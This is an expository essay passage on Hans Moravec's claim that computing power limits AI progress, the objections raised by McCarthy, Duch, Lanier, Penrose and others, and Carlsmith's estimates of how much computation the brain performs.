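Both also save effort by working in stages. Suppose a design has 30 parts, with two options for each. Trying every combination takes 2^30 trials, about a billion. A designer who perfects six subassemblies of five parts each needs only 6 × 2^5 = 192 trials, and perhaps another 2^6 = 64 to fit the subassemblies together. Moravec added that a design made this way will probably use more parts and run less efficiently than the best possible one. The saved effort is worth that inefficiency when parts are cheap, which is why he wanted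 cheap computing.

He later quantified the argument. In 1998 he told Hanson that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including the failures. But each experiment was an animal's whole life, so repeating the search on a computer might take far more computing than running the brain it found. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, used evolutionary time as a measure of engineering difficulty. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains like a guppy's about 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, so the remaining 350 million years might take them about 35. This estimate assumes that a million years of evolution corresponds to the same amount of engineering at every stage.

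His comparisons with animals also raise a difficulty. By his figures, an elephant's brain is about six times the size of a human's and a killer whale's seven times, yet neither species has built a technological culture. Moravec acknowledged this and attributed human technology to cultural evolution, the passing on of ideas and methods, adding that modern humans were probably not the most intelligent individuals on the planet. If he was right, something other than the brain's computing power explains why humans developed technology and elephants did not. Robots could start from human culture, so the view that they need only more computing power survives, but a computer as powerful as a human brain would need that culture as well.

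### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his 1976 essay, Moravec wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, and that the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". A critic could have used this against the essay by arguing that if so much extra power had achieved so little, there was no reason to expect more from the next increase.

In the 1998 article Moravec answered that the extra power had not reached AI programs. Computer power in general grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Around 1960 the few AI centres had some of the largest computers, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of a MIPS. Budgets then shrank, and laboratories kept ageing machines through the 1970s. In the 1980s groups bought Vax computers at $100,000 each, and later in the decade individual researchers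 got Sun-3 workstations at about $10,000. Both provided about 1 MIPS, so the field had gained cheaper and more numerous computers rather than more power for each program.

Supercomputers existed, but Moravec explained in 2003 that using one to control a robot made no economic sense. The computer could at best replace a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour, and supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

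By 1990 a 1-MIPS personal computer cost $1,000, and nobody needed a cheaper one. Buyers began to get faster computers instead of cheaper ones, and the power available to AI programs reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, slightly more than doubling every year. In the same years programs learned to read print and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across country. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for sixty years.

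Comparing chess with the rest of AI gives a rough test of the argument. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, so chess programs kept getting faster during the decades when the rest of AI stood still, and their play kept improving. Moravec noted in 1977 that a Northwestern University program had just won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those chess programmers had used before.

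For robot vision, the 1998 article matches abilities to the power they need when a program must keep up with live pictures:

| Computing power | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as in smart bombs, cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads, as Navlab did on long trips |
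| 1,000 MIPS | Keep a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter, such as one part in a bin of parts |

The last line is a projection. Programs could already find objects in clutter, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. That is roughly 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would execute in under four seconds.

### Did power do it?

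The robots that drove across country in the 1990s had faster computers than the robots of the 1980s, which could not reliably cross a room. They also had different programs, written by people with ten more years of experience. Moravec's ladder of vision tasks includes only the growth in computing power, although experience and ideas grew at the same time.

Moravec's own work gives some idea of how much the ideas contributed. He recounted in 2003 that his laboratory had found a way in the 1980s to make maps from unreliable sensors. The program divides the surroundings into a grid and adds up the evidence that each cell is empty or full. A three-dimensional grid would be a thousand times richer than a flat one but seemed to need far too much computing. In 1992 he found shortcuts that reduced the computing needed a hundredfold. The resulting program could guide a robot indoors at a slow walk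 on a 1,000-MIPS computer. Without the shortcuts it would have needed about 100,000 MIPS, which is beyond the last row of the table. Computers became about 500 times faster between 1990 and 1998, so the shortcuts gave this one program a speedup a fifth as large.

There are signs of the same thing during the plateau. By 1984 Neptune could cross a room in less than a fifth of the time the Stanford cart had needed for its course, although laboratory computers had stayed near 1 MIPS. The two distances may have differed, but better programming probably accounts for part of the improvement. EQP is another example. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and a PDP-10 with enough memory could have done the same work in just under five years. That is a very long time to wait for a program, but much less than the sixty years people had spent trying to prove the conjecture.

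Hanson objected to the choice of examples. He observed that progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by speed, and had worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by working only on the conscious surface of thought. He thought human intuition needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would help collect that knowledge faster, and Moravec did not answer directly.

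The record therefore supports the claim that robots need computing power to see and move in real time. It is also fair evidence that a lack of computing power held them back, especially with chess as the comparison. But it can't show that more power was enough, because every example also required a new program. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

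### Exchanging computing power for invention

By 2000 Moravec had explained more carefully how computing power and ideas are related. The relationship depends on grain, the size of the piece of brain whose function a program reproduces. He assumed the grain of an edge detector to get his figure of 10^14.

A programmer could instead imitate every neuron separately. This takes more computing, "maybe a lot", but the programmer no longer has to discover how the neurons work together to detect an edge or do anything else. Moravec wrote that, given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain, only the demands on instruments and computers would be daunting.

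A programmer could also choose a coarser grain and write a program that abstractly reproduces a whole faculty, such as reasoning or vision. Many more programs of this kind are possible, and the best may need very little computing power, but finding one takes far more invention. Moravec acknowledged that it might take geniuses lifetimes.

Within limits, then, computing power and good ideas can substitute for each other. Moravec had noticed a small version of this in 1976, when he wrote that design time "varies inversely with the execution efficiency" of a program. McCarthy and Moravec can agree on this and still disagree about which will become easier to come by first. Computing power was getting cheaper every year, but nobody could say that good ideas were becoming easier to come by.

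The exchange has limits at both ends. Simulating every neuron requires a wiring diagram and accurate models of the cells, which a faster computer doesn't provide. Moravec expected brain imaging to improve, but not quickly enough for this approach to succeed first. He cited a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems: it is usually easier to build a circuit with a certain behaviour than to work out how an existing circuit produces it. At the coarse end, extra power doesn't help much, because the missing part is the program. A compiler can't easily turn a neuron-by-neuron simulation into an efficient program either, because, as Moravec pointed out, it would have to solve the problem of AI by itself.

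He also did not say how much hardware progress a given improvement in software could replace. His 1992 shortcuts suggest an answer for one case, since they cut the computation needed a hundredfold, which was equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress.

Moravec favored an approach between programming conscious reasoning and simulating neurons, in which robot builders write efficient programs for seeing and moving and improve them step by step. As far as anyone knew, human-scale intelligence had never developed from either of those starting points, but animals had reached it through perception and movement. He planned four generations of robots that would follow the same path.

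### How much he claimed

Moravec claimed that "no great intellectual leaps" were needed, but he allowed for smaller ones. As early as 1976, he described AI as "incremental improvements and occasional insights into sub-problems". In the 1998 article he wrote that computer chess took "a handful of good ideas", which programmers had picked by trial and error from a larger number. It also took stored openings and endings, good scoring of positions, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. He expected the last generation of robots to take its reasoning programs from traditional AI, which he had criticised for years.

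Moravec also argued that learning became more important as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best programs were hand-made and made the most of every instruction. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against a wide range of hypotheses, and it had so many settings that a learning procedure adjusted them better than an overworked programmer. Programs that read print, for instance, relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters around 1990, but later ones learned all their data from examples.

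Moravec saw a parallel in biology. An insect's genome holds a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of its 100,000 neurons. The human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to do the same for 100 billion neurons, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures that experience shapes. This supports the case for computing power because it suggests that a short design can grow into a mind with enough capacity and experience, although someone must still discover the learning procedure.

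Moravec came closest to saying how strong his claim was in a small model he made for Hanson. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human equivalence takes 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers become powerful enough in year 20. If the funders dismiss half of the researchers and double the power for the rest, the computers are ready in year 19. If only ten researchers remain, each with a supercomputer, the computers are ready in year 14. But Moravec thought that many contributions depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so ten people could not do enough trial and error by then.

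Hanson replied that the model still lacked the number of trials needed and the cost of each. He noted that if extra workers never hindered one another, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

In 1998 Moravec considered computing power the bottleneck, or "the pacing factor", under the circumstances of the time. He was sure that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received computers capable of 100 trillion operations per second overnight. Unlike in the 1970s, he thought computing power would be enough only if a large industry and decades of trial and error came with it.

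### Too pessimistic, then too optimistic

In 1976 Moravec considered the objection that other researchers should have noticed such a severe shortage, and answered that many had. In the early days of AI, people commonly thought that existing computers might be much too small, but they hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. When that failed, he wrote, researchers avoided the problem because they felt they could do nothing about it and feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. In 1977 he added that, as a result, they used less powerful computers than they could have had.

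He also blamed "scientific snobbery". Many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. They wanted to discover the laws of intelligence before building machines based on them, and they looked down on anyone who called AI an engineering problem of scale.

Moravec offered no documents or names to support the charge about funding, and a bad motive would not make the other side wrong. In a more generous account from 2003, he wrote that most AI laboratories believed 1 MIPS could support any human skill with the right program. He thought this belief was defensible in the 1970s because reasoning and game-playing programs were then performing at modest human levels. The few people working on vision and robots noticed the shortage of computing power first, since a single picture could fill their computer's memory.

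In 2004 Moravec recalled that his first estimate, a trillion operations per second, had struck people as "horribly pessimistic". Their own hopes had been much higher. Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of early AI forecasts quotes his remark in *Mind Children* that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". A millionfold gap in computing power was terrible news to someone with that goal. By 1998 many long-time researchers scoffed at Moravec as too optimistic. He expected intelligent machines within a few decades, and they thought a few centuries more believable.

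Moravec's estimate for the brain had risen a hundredfold in the meantime, so he had not become more hopeful about the size of the task. His critics in the 1970s thought he asked for far too much computing power, while those in the 1990s thought he expected intelligence far too soon.

The later critics had some reason for doubt. In 1976 Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy human equivalence, by which he meant about a million MIPS, in ten years. In 1998 he reported that the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. That much computing power had therefore become available up to twelve years later than he forecast, and at several times the price.

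Opinion has since shifted again. The essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, writes of Moravec's "vindication" and says that hardly anyone believed him until the past few years. Moravec gave *New York* magazine a rare interview in 2026, and Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports his view that the forecast from *Mind Children* is more or less on track. According to a Chinese summary of the interview, Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), he admitted one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people coded for particular functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, would advance so far so quickly. In 1998 he had told his reviewers that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior for robots".

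## The case that new ideas are needed

Moravec dated his first essay 12 May 1976. By 29 May, John McCarthy had filed nine short remarks on it in the laboratory's computer, titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. McCarthy saw no guarantee that AI's existing ideas were adequate for human-level intelligence or vision, even on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the million-fold increase Moravec asked for. He also thought that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision", but he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's increase.

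These statements are consistent, because a program for human-level intelligence might run on a small computer and still be so hard to find that a fast computer is the quickest way to look for it. McCarthy could have supported buying every machine Moravec wanted, since he denied only that the machines would be enough. His "perhaps" also puts him a little closer to Moravec than it first seems, because Moravec thought small computers were worst at sensing.

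### Evolution and design

Moravec had written that all modern animals more than a few cells in size have nervous systems, so the advantages of neurons must be overwhelming. McCarthy replied that this was fallacious if Moravec meant it as an argument for building AI from neural networks, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". A species changes by small steps and has to survive each one, so it can't discard its design and start again as an engineer can. McCarthy allowed that he might have misunderstood, and that Moravec might only be comparing neurons with hormones. Moravec does make that comparison in the essay, saying that neurons carry more kinds of signal in a given volume.

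The objection still matters for the estimate of human equivalence. The brain shows how much computing is enough for intelligence in a design that evolved. If engineers can reach designs that evolution can't, some might need far less computing, so an estimate based on the brain isn't a lower limit.

McCarthy also disputed Moravec's remark that modern humans are probably not the most intelligent individuals on the planet, and thought they probably were. Neither man had a measurement, but if McCarthy was right, the way a brain is organised can matter more than its size, since a killer whale's brain is seven times the size of a human's.

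Moravec had been encouraged that evolution needed only two billion years to get from inanimate matter to a technological civilisation. McCarthy answered that most of that time apparently went into the lower levels, perhaps even into single cells that had not yet evolved sex. The total is therefore weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to achieve. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, avoided this problem with an early version of his evolutionary timetable. It started at the first neuron and matched each 300 million years of evolution with about 30 years of technology, which gave a date of 2010 for truly smart machines. They did not arrive by then, which counts against his assumption that equal stretches of evolution take engineers equal effort to match.

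### One picture in 44 hours

McCarthy wrote that he shared the general optimism but called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known "simply false", and he supported this with a test.

Since a slow computer with enough memory only needs more time than a fast one, Moravec's own figures give the wait for one picture. He had put a simple operator at 160 seconds on a PDP-10 and credited the visual system with a thousand of them:

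1,000 × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds

Moravec had calculated that the eye was 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10. The eye handles a picture in a tenth of a second, so the PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy put the time on the KL-10, a newer model, at 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If anyone knew a brute-force solution to vision, Moravec could run it on one photograph over a weekend and show people the result.

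McCarthy could have made the test harder to evade by using Moravec's own reduction from 1.6 million PDP-10s to 100,000, a factor of 16. He left it out, though he thought the reduction should be even larger. With it, the picture would take 10,000 seconds on one PDP-10, or under three hours.

His figure for the KL-10 seems to overstate its speed. In 1998 Moravec rated the laboratory's KL-10 at 1.5 MIPS and the older model at just under 1. At that ratio, the picture would take roughly 30 hours instead of nine. But the argument is the same whether it takes nine hours or 44.

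Memory is a more serious obstacle. The PDP-10 held 9.4 million bits, so a picture of a million points would nearly fill it at eight bits a point. A program could work through the picture in pieces and keep the rest on disk, though that takes longer. People usually see things in motion, and ten seconds of moving pictures would have taken about six months to process. But people also recognise chairs in photographs, so a single still picture is a fair test of a large part of vision.

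Moravec's best answer comes from his work on the cart, where he often needed tens of pictures to judge a change to his program. If he needed 30 pictures at 44 hours each, testing one change would take 55 days, and testing a hundred would take 15 years. At McCarthy's nine hours a picture, testing a hundred would take three years, but only for someone who had the whole computer to himself, and Moravec shared his with the rest of the laboratory.

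So a patient researcher can do without a fast computer for one run of a finished program, but not for the hundreds of runs it takes to finish one. This is a good defence of the claim that computing power was the bottleneck, but not of the claim that McCarthy was attacking. Somebody who needs hundreds of runs doesn't know the solution yet, because one run would be enough if they did. Moravec's appeal to brute-force solutions and his argument from experiments therefore undermine each other.

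Moravec kept both anyway. The sentence about known solutions is still in the 1977 version, in which he thanks McCarthy among others for suggestions, and it appears again in 1978. Moravec was more careful in *The Endless Frontier*, where he wrote that a powerful enough computer must also be "properly programmed", and that how long this would take was "a matter of controversy".

McCarthy's success was also narrow. The absence of a demonstration shows that nobody had the program in 1976, but it doesn't show what was missing, which might have been a great discovery or a few hundred small corrections of the kind Moravec wanted to make. The test also assumes that a person writes the thousand operators. If the program has to learn them from examples, a single pass through a million pictures at 44 hours each takes about 5,000 years, so it needs a faster machine.

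### Newtons, Einsteins and Faradays

McCarthy held to his view for the rest of his career. In 2004 Moravec recalled that McCarthy, his adviser, had written in many essays that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy had joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different list and dates it to 1978: 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

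She takes this as a resigned admission, though the decimal points suggest a joke, and he may have told it more than one way. The longer version, with its five Faradays and a third of a Manhattan Project, is more favorable to Moravec because it implies that the field needs a lot of laboratory equipment as well as theory. Michael Faraday was an experimenter who used little mathematics, and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was a huge engineering project.

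In *What is artificial intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for general readers, McCarthy noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. His own opinion was that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". This is very hard to test, because the lack of such a program so far doesn't show that one is impossible, and only somebody who wrote it could settle the matter. McCarthy's view also gives forecasters no way to estimate a date, as Moravec did from a chart of computer prices, because nobody can say when a discovery will come.

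Moravec thought the opinion had done some harm. He told Hanson in 1998 that AI researchers had gone without powerful computers mainly because they couldn't afford them, but to a lesser extent because McCarthy and others believed the field didn't need them and had passed this attitude on to generations of students.

McCarthy wanted the Newtons and Einsteins to discover how a program could handle everyday situations, where there is no fixed limit on which facts may matter. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and the demand for useful products had led many people to redefine AI so that a person still did part of the work. He called this settling for a "bounded informatic situation". Chess is an example, because the rules and the board contain every relevant fact, and people settled what those facts were before anybody wrote a program. In contrast, somebody planning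 a drive to the airport may have to think about roadworks, a strike or a lost passport, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance.

McCarthy wanted a theory of how to reason in that situation. One part is nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion and withdrawing it when new facts come in. A driver assumes that the car will start until he learns that the battery is flat. Ordinary mathematical logic doesn't work this way, since adding a premise never invalidates a proof. Another part is using approximate concepts. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but people have certainly climbed it. On this view, we would learn almost nothing about common sense by making a chess program a million times faster, because a person has already done the hard part by deciding which facts the program has to consider.

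McCarthy still expected AI to reach human level. In slides for a talk, he answered the question of whether it ever would with "Sure", and expected "smart robot servants" (McCarthy, 2004). He considered understanding intelligence a difficult scientific problem, but one of a kind that scientists had often solved. He advised researchers to look for their own *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it reveals how heredity works. He doubted that much of the research aimed at a quick payoff was on any path to human-level AI. Moravec's later plan depended on that kind of research, since he expected a robot industry to fund the search by selling each generation of robots.

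Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy, also worried about what researchers chose to work on. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, he complained at a mathematics meeting that the field was neglecting its deepest long-range goals. Faster computers would not have resolved this complaint about priorities.

### The reviewers of 1998

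Moravec's 1998 article drew a similar response from Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland. In the peer commentary he said he was surprised by so much emphasis on speed. He pointed to the Fifth Generation project, Japan's 1980s programme to build computers for AI. Its managers had advertised how many logical inferences per second the machines would perform, but the project achieved little.

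Duch wrote that speed was "just one necessary condition" and that a machine also needed the proper structure. In chess the structure is fairly simple, a tree of possible moves and some rules of thumb for searching it. It is much more complex in Go, and more complex still in everyday thinking. He listed problems that he did not expect speed to solve, including how to represent time, space and complicated knowledge. Others were already the subject of large projects. CYC was an attempt to give a computer a huge store of common knowledge, and Cog was a humanoid robot meant to learn by having a body.

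Duch's historical example is weaker evidence than it looks. By Moravec's figures, the supercomputers of 1990 did a billion calculations a second, a hundred-thousandth of what he thought a brain does, so the failure of a machine from that period wouldn't show that one with enough power would also fail.

Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while the computers AI had used were, by his estimate, a hundred million times too weak, so a 1-MIPS computer matches a hundred-thousandth of a mouse's brain. This is a vivid argument that power is necessary, but Duch had already granted that. It doesn't address structure, because a mouse and a person both inherit the structure of their brains from evolution, and a computer doesn't. On structure, Moravec returned to his argument that engineers could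 repeat evolution's trial and error, and added that they could cheat "by occasionally peeking at the biological answers".

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, also reached the new-ideas view, starting from Moravec's arithmetic. He guessed that one $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess chips. An engineer could then give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for less than $6,000 and reprogram it for tasks other than chess. If so, he concluded, the hardware for human-level AI was already on sale, and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming.

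Clemmensen had not tried this, and Moravec rated Deep Blue at only a thirtieth of a brain's computing power. But the added chips for 30 such machines would have cost under $180,000. Even with the 30 desktops included, the total would probably have been less than the cost of one of the million-dollar computers Moravec remembered using in the 1970s. In his reply, Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps but warned that the advantage may not last. He looked forward to seeing what the chips would contribute to AI but didn't say what a laboratory should run on them.

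David Villa suggested spending twenty million dollars on a supercomputer to prove that human-level intelligence was possible in a machine. This was McCarthy's test with a bigger computer, since if power is enough, buying it should produce the intelligence. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions, because buying such a computer would create continuing expenses, and that nobody with the money saw a use for it. He preferred to work patiently towards AI around 2020. A crash project, he wrote, "might, possibly, bring it a few years sooner". He would have expected more from such a project if he had thought the programs were ready.

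Anders Sandberg ended his comments by asking, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec replied to his points about MIPS and the retina but did not answer the question.

### Something nobody has imagined

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose group at MIT built Cog, asked in *Nature* in 2001 why robots and simulated creatures still fell so far short of living ones. He gave four possible reasons: their builders might have a few settings wrong, use models that were too simple, lack computing power, or be missing something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined.

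The first three reasons fit Moravec's view that robots need more computing power, because a more complicated model needs a faster computer, which can also try more settings. Only the fourth counts against him. Steady improvement as researchers enlarge their models and search the settings more widely would favor the first three reasons, while performance that levels off however much they add would favor the fourth.

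Brooks's missing ingredient might be a mathematical idea about ordinary matter rather than anything mysterious. Nobody had a precise notion of computation before the 1930s, and a person without it could have taken a working computer apart and still not understood what it did. The suggestion's weakness is that it fits any failure. It doesn't tell a builder what to look for, whereas a builder who blames computing power can say how much more he needs.

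### Software that doesn't keep up

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, made a more practical objection in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000). He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but argued that software was not improving with it. In his experience software got worse, because programmers used up each gain in speed with larger and slower programs. Large programs were also brittle, so one small mistake could make the whole program fail. Lanier thought the field lacked a way to make very large programs that work.

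If each doubling of speed goes into programs that waste twice as much, the user gains nothing. This is a direct objection to the idea that the programs will follow once the power is available. It applies as much to a payroll system as to a robot, so it doesn't depend on there being a secret of the mind. Moravec's own figures allow for a lot of waste, since a program in interpreted Lisp could need a hundred times the power of the same program in machine language.

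Lanier's objection is strongest against programs that people write line by line, such as the robot minds made of hand-coded modules that Moravec expected. Moravec later said that this was the part of the forecast he got wrong. The objection is weaker against programs that learn their millions of settings, because nobody has to write those settings and the part that people do write can stay small. Moravec had noted in the 1998 article that most of the content of large robot programs already came from examples.

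### Physics that no computer can imitate

Roger Penrose thought Moravec's estimate careful for its kind, but in his review of *Mind Children* (1990) he rejected the assumption behind it. He held that conscious minds depend on physical processes that no computer can imitate, in which case no amount of computing power would be equivalent to a brain.

Penrose's main argument, from his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements about whole numbers that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules can't prove. A mathematician who trusts the rules can nevertheless see that the statement is true. Penrose argued that the mathematician is therefore not merely following those rules, and that since the same goes for any other such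 set, no program captures what mathematicians do. The known laws of physics seemed to him to be computable, so he looked for an explanation in laws still unknown, where quantum theory meets gravity.

The doubtful step is the mathematician's trust that the rules are consistent. Gödel's statement is true only if they are, and nobody could check that for a set of rules as complicated as a working brain. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so whatever rules they follow may not be consistent. A computer can conclude, just as a person can, that the statement is true if the rules are consistent.

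Penrose's argument is also about insight and consciousness, and it has more to do with mathematicians than with robots. A machine might clear a table or find its way across a room without either, unless those tasks turn out to require them.

In the peer commentary, Paul Hughes raised a milder objection. He suggested that microtubules, the tiny protein tubes inside every neuron, might do computing of their own, in which case he thought the estimate should rise at least a hundredfold. A bigger computer would meet this objection, so it challenges Moravec's number but not the view that robots need only more computing power. Moravec replied that his estimate started from what the whole retina does, so it already included whatever goes on inside the cells. Duch, more bluntly, pointed out that all complex cells have microtubules and asked why our minds should then depend on our brains in particular.

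### How large is a new idea?

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec described two groups of opponents. One believed that computation lacked some human mental principle, "of physical, situational or supernatural kind, per taste". The other, inside AI, believed that the hardware was sufficient but the concepts were missing. He called the two views related. Both groups deny that computing power is enough, but they disagree about what is missing, and different evidence would count against each view.

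| Who | The new principle | Could a computer use it? | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | A theory of common-sense reasoning | Yes, even one from the 1970s | Programs that acquire common sense without anybody having such a theory |
| Duch | The right structure for knowledge and behaviour | Yes, if it is also fast enough | One simple structure that works for chess, Go and everyday tasks |
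| Brooks, fourth reason | Unknown, perhaps a new mathematical idea | Perhaps | Steady improvement from larger models and wider search |
| Lanier | A way to build large programs that work | Yes | Very large programs that become more reliable as they grow |
| Penrose | New laws of physics | No | A computer that matches people at whatever he says needs insight |

McCarthy's view is the closest to Moravec's, but they still disagree partly about how large the new ideas must be. Moravec allowed for occasional insights, while McCarthy measured the shortage of ideas in Einsteins. Many inventions, such as a better learning procedure, fall between the two, and one man could call them useful tricks while the other called them discoveries. Unless they agree on how to classify such inventions, historical evidence can't show which of them is right.

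One way to answer the question is to imagine giving the researchers of 1976 a computer of 100 million MIPS. If they would have produced the invention within a few years of ordinary experiment, it is one of the programs Moravec expected to follow from more computing power. If they would have needed a quite different idea first, McCarthy was right about the invention.

The question is hard even where more computing power clearly seems to explain the success. New Savanna (2026) quotes Samuel Albanie, a vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing programs by hand, building in clever assumptions about images. In early 2021, a simple system beat his approach because its makers had used far more computing to train it. The result shocked Albanie and convinced him of the case for computing power, which he discovered Moravec had made in 1976. But the simple system still had to learn from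 examples, and in 1976 few people had any idea how to train a neural network with many layers.

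## How much computation does a brain perform?

Whether or not robots also need new ideas, Moravec's forecast depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He extrapolated his figure of 10^14 instructions per second from one small piece of tissue. Others have made estimates by counting synapses, simulating neurons, measuring energy, and comparing the brain with artificial networks. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) surveyed these methods for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts.

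Joe Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any task a brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. A builder can work out how many bricks would do the work of the steel, and that many will be enough. But a better design might need far fewer, and studying the steel bridge won't reveal how many fewer.

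Carlsmith found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match a brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Moravec's figure is within the plausible range and is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, though instructions and FLOPs are different units. Carlsmith warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

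### Counting spikes

The most common method starts from spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. It multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the cost of imitating what one spike does. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes a second, and five bits of information in each spike:

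10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He gave this as 10^17 operations per second.

Carlsmith thought 100 spikes a second was far too many. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10, and even these rates may be too high because researchers tend to record from the busiest cells. Energy also limits the rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, and that 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1. Changing only the spike rate to this range lowers Bostrom's estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

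Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which implies that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses every second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse. That takes one addition, or one FLOP, and Carlsmith guessed that eight bits of precision would be enough. The effect of a real synapse builds up and fades over several milliseconds. Real synapses also sometimes fail to pass on a spike, and their strength changes with experience. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for the fading effect and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith's high figure was 100 FLOPs per spike, which gives the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

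Learning could take more computation than this, since nobody knows how the brain does it. Engineering methods suggest a modest amount, because artificial networks usually learn by sending an error signal backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards. Some experts were open to much higher figures. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting the ion channels in its cell membranes, and these channels far outnumber synapses.

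The brain also contains glia, cells that mostly support neurons but may also process some information. Recent counts found about one glial cell per neuron, though scientists long believed there were ten. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith therefore doubted that glia would add much to the brain's total computation.

His range depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is passing through it. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. A program can in principle skip idle synapses, although ordinary chips do this poorly.

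### Is a neuron simple?

A program that imitates the brain's neurons must also work out when each one fires. Researchers have many models for this, and their costs differ enormously. Carlsmith compared several of them for a brain of 10^11 neurons:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in many artificial networks: add up the inputs and output the sum if it is positive, otherwise zero | 100 | 10^13 |
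| Eugene Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe currents through the cell membrane | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| An artificial network trained to copy a detailed model of a cortical neuron | about 10^10 | 10^21 |
| The detailed model itself | about 10^13 | 10^24 |

Carlsmith thought that running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every neuron would probably be more than enough. His main doubt came from the artificial network in the fourth row.

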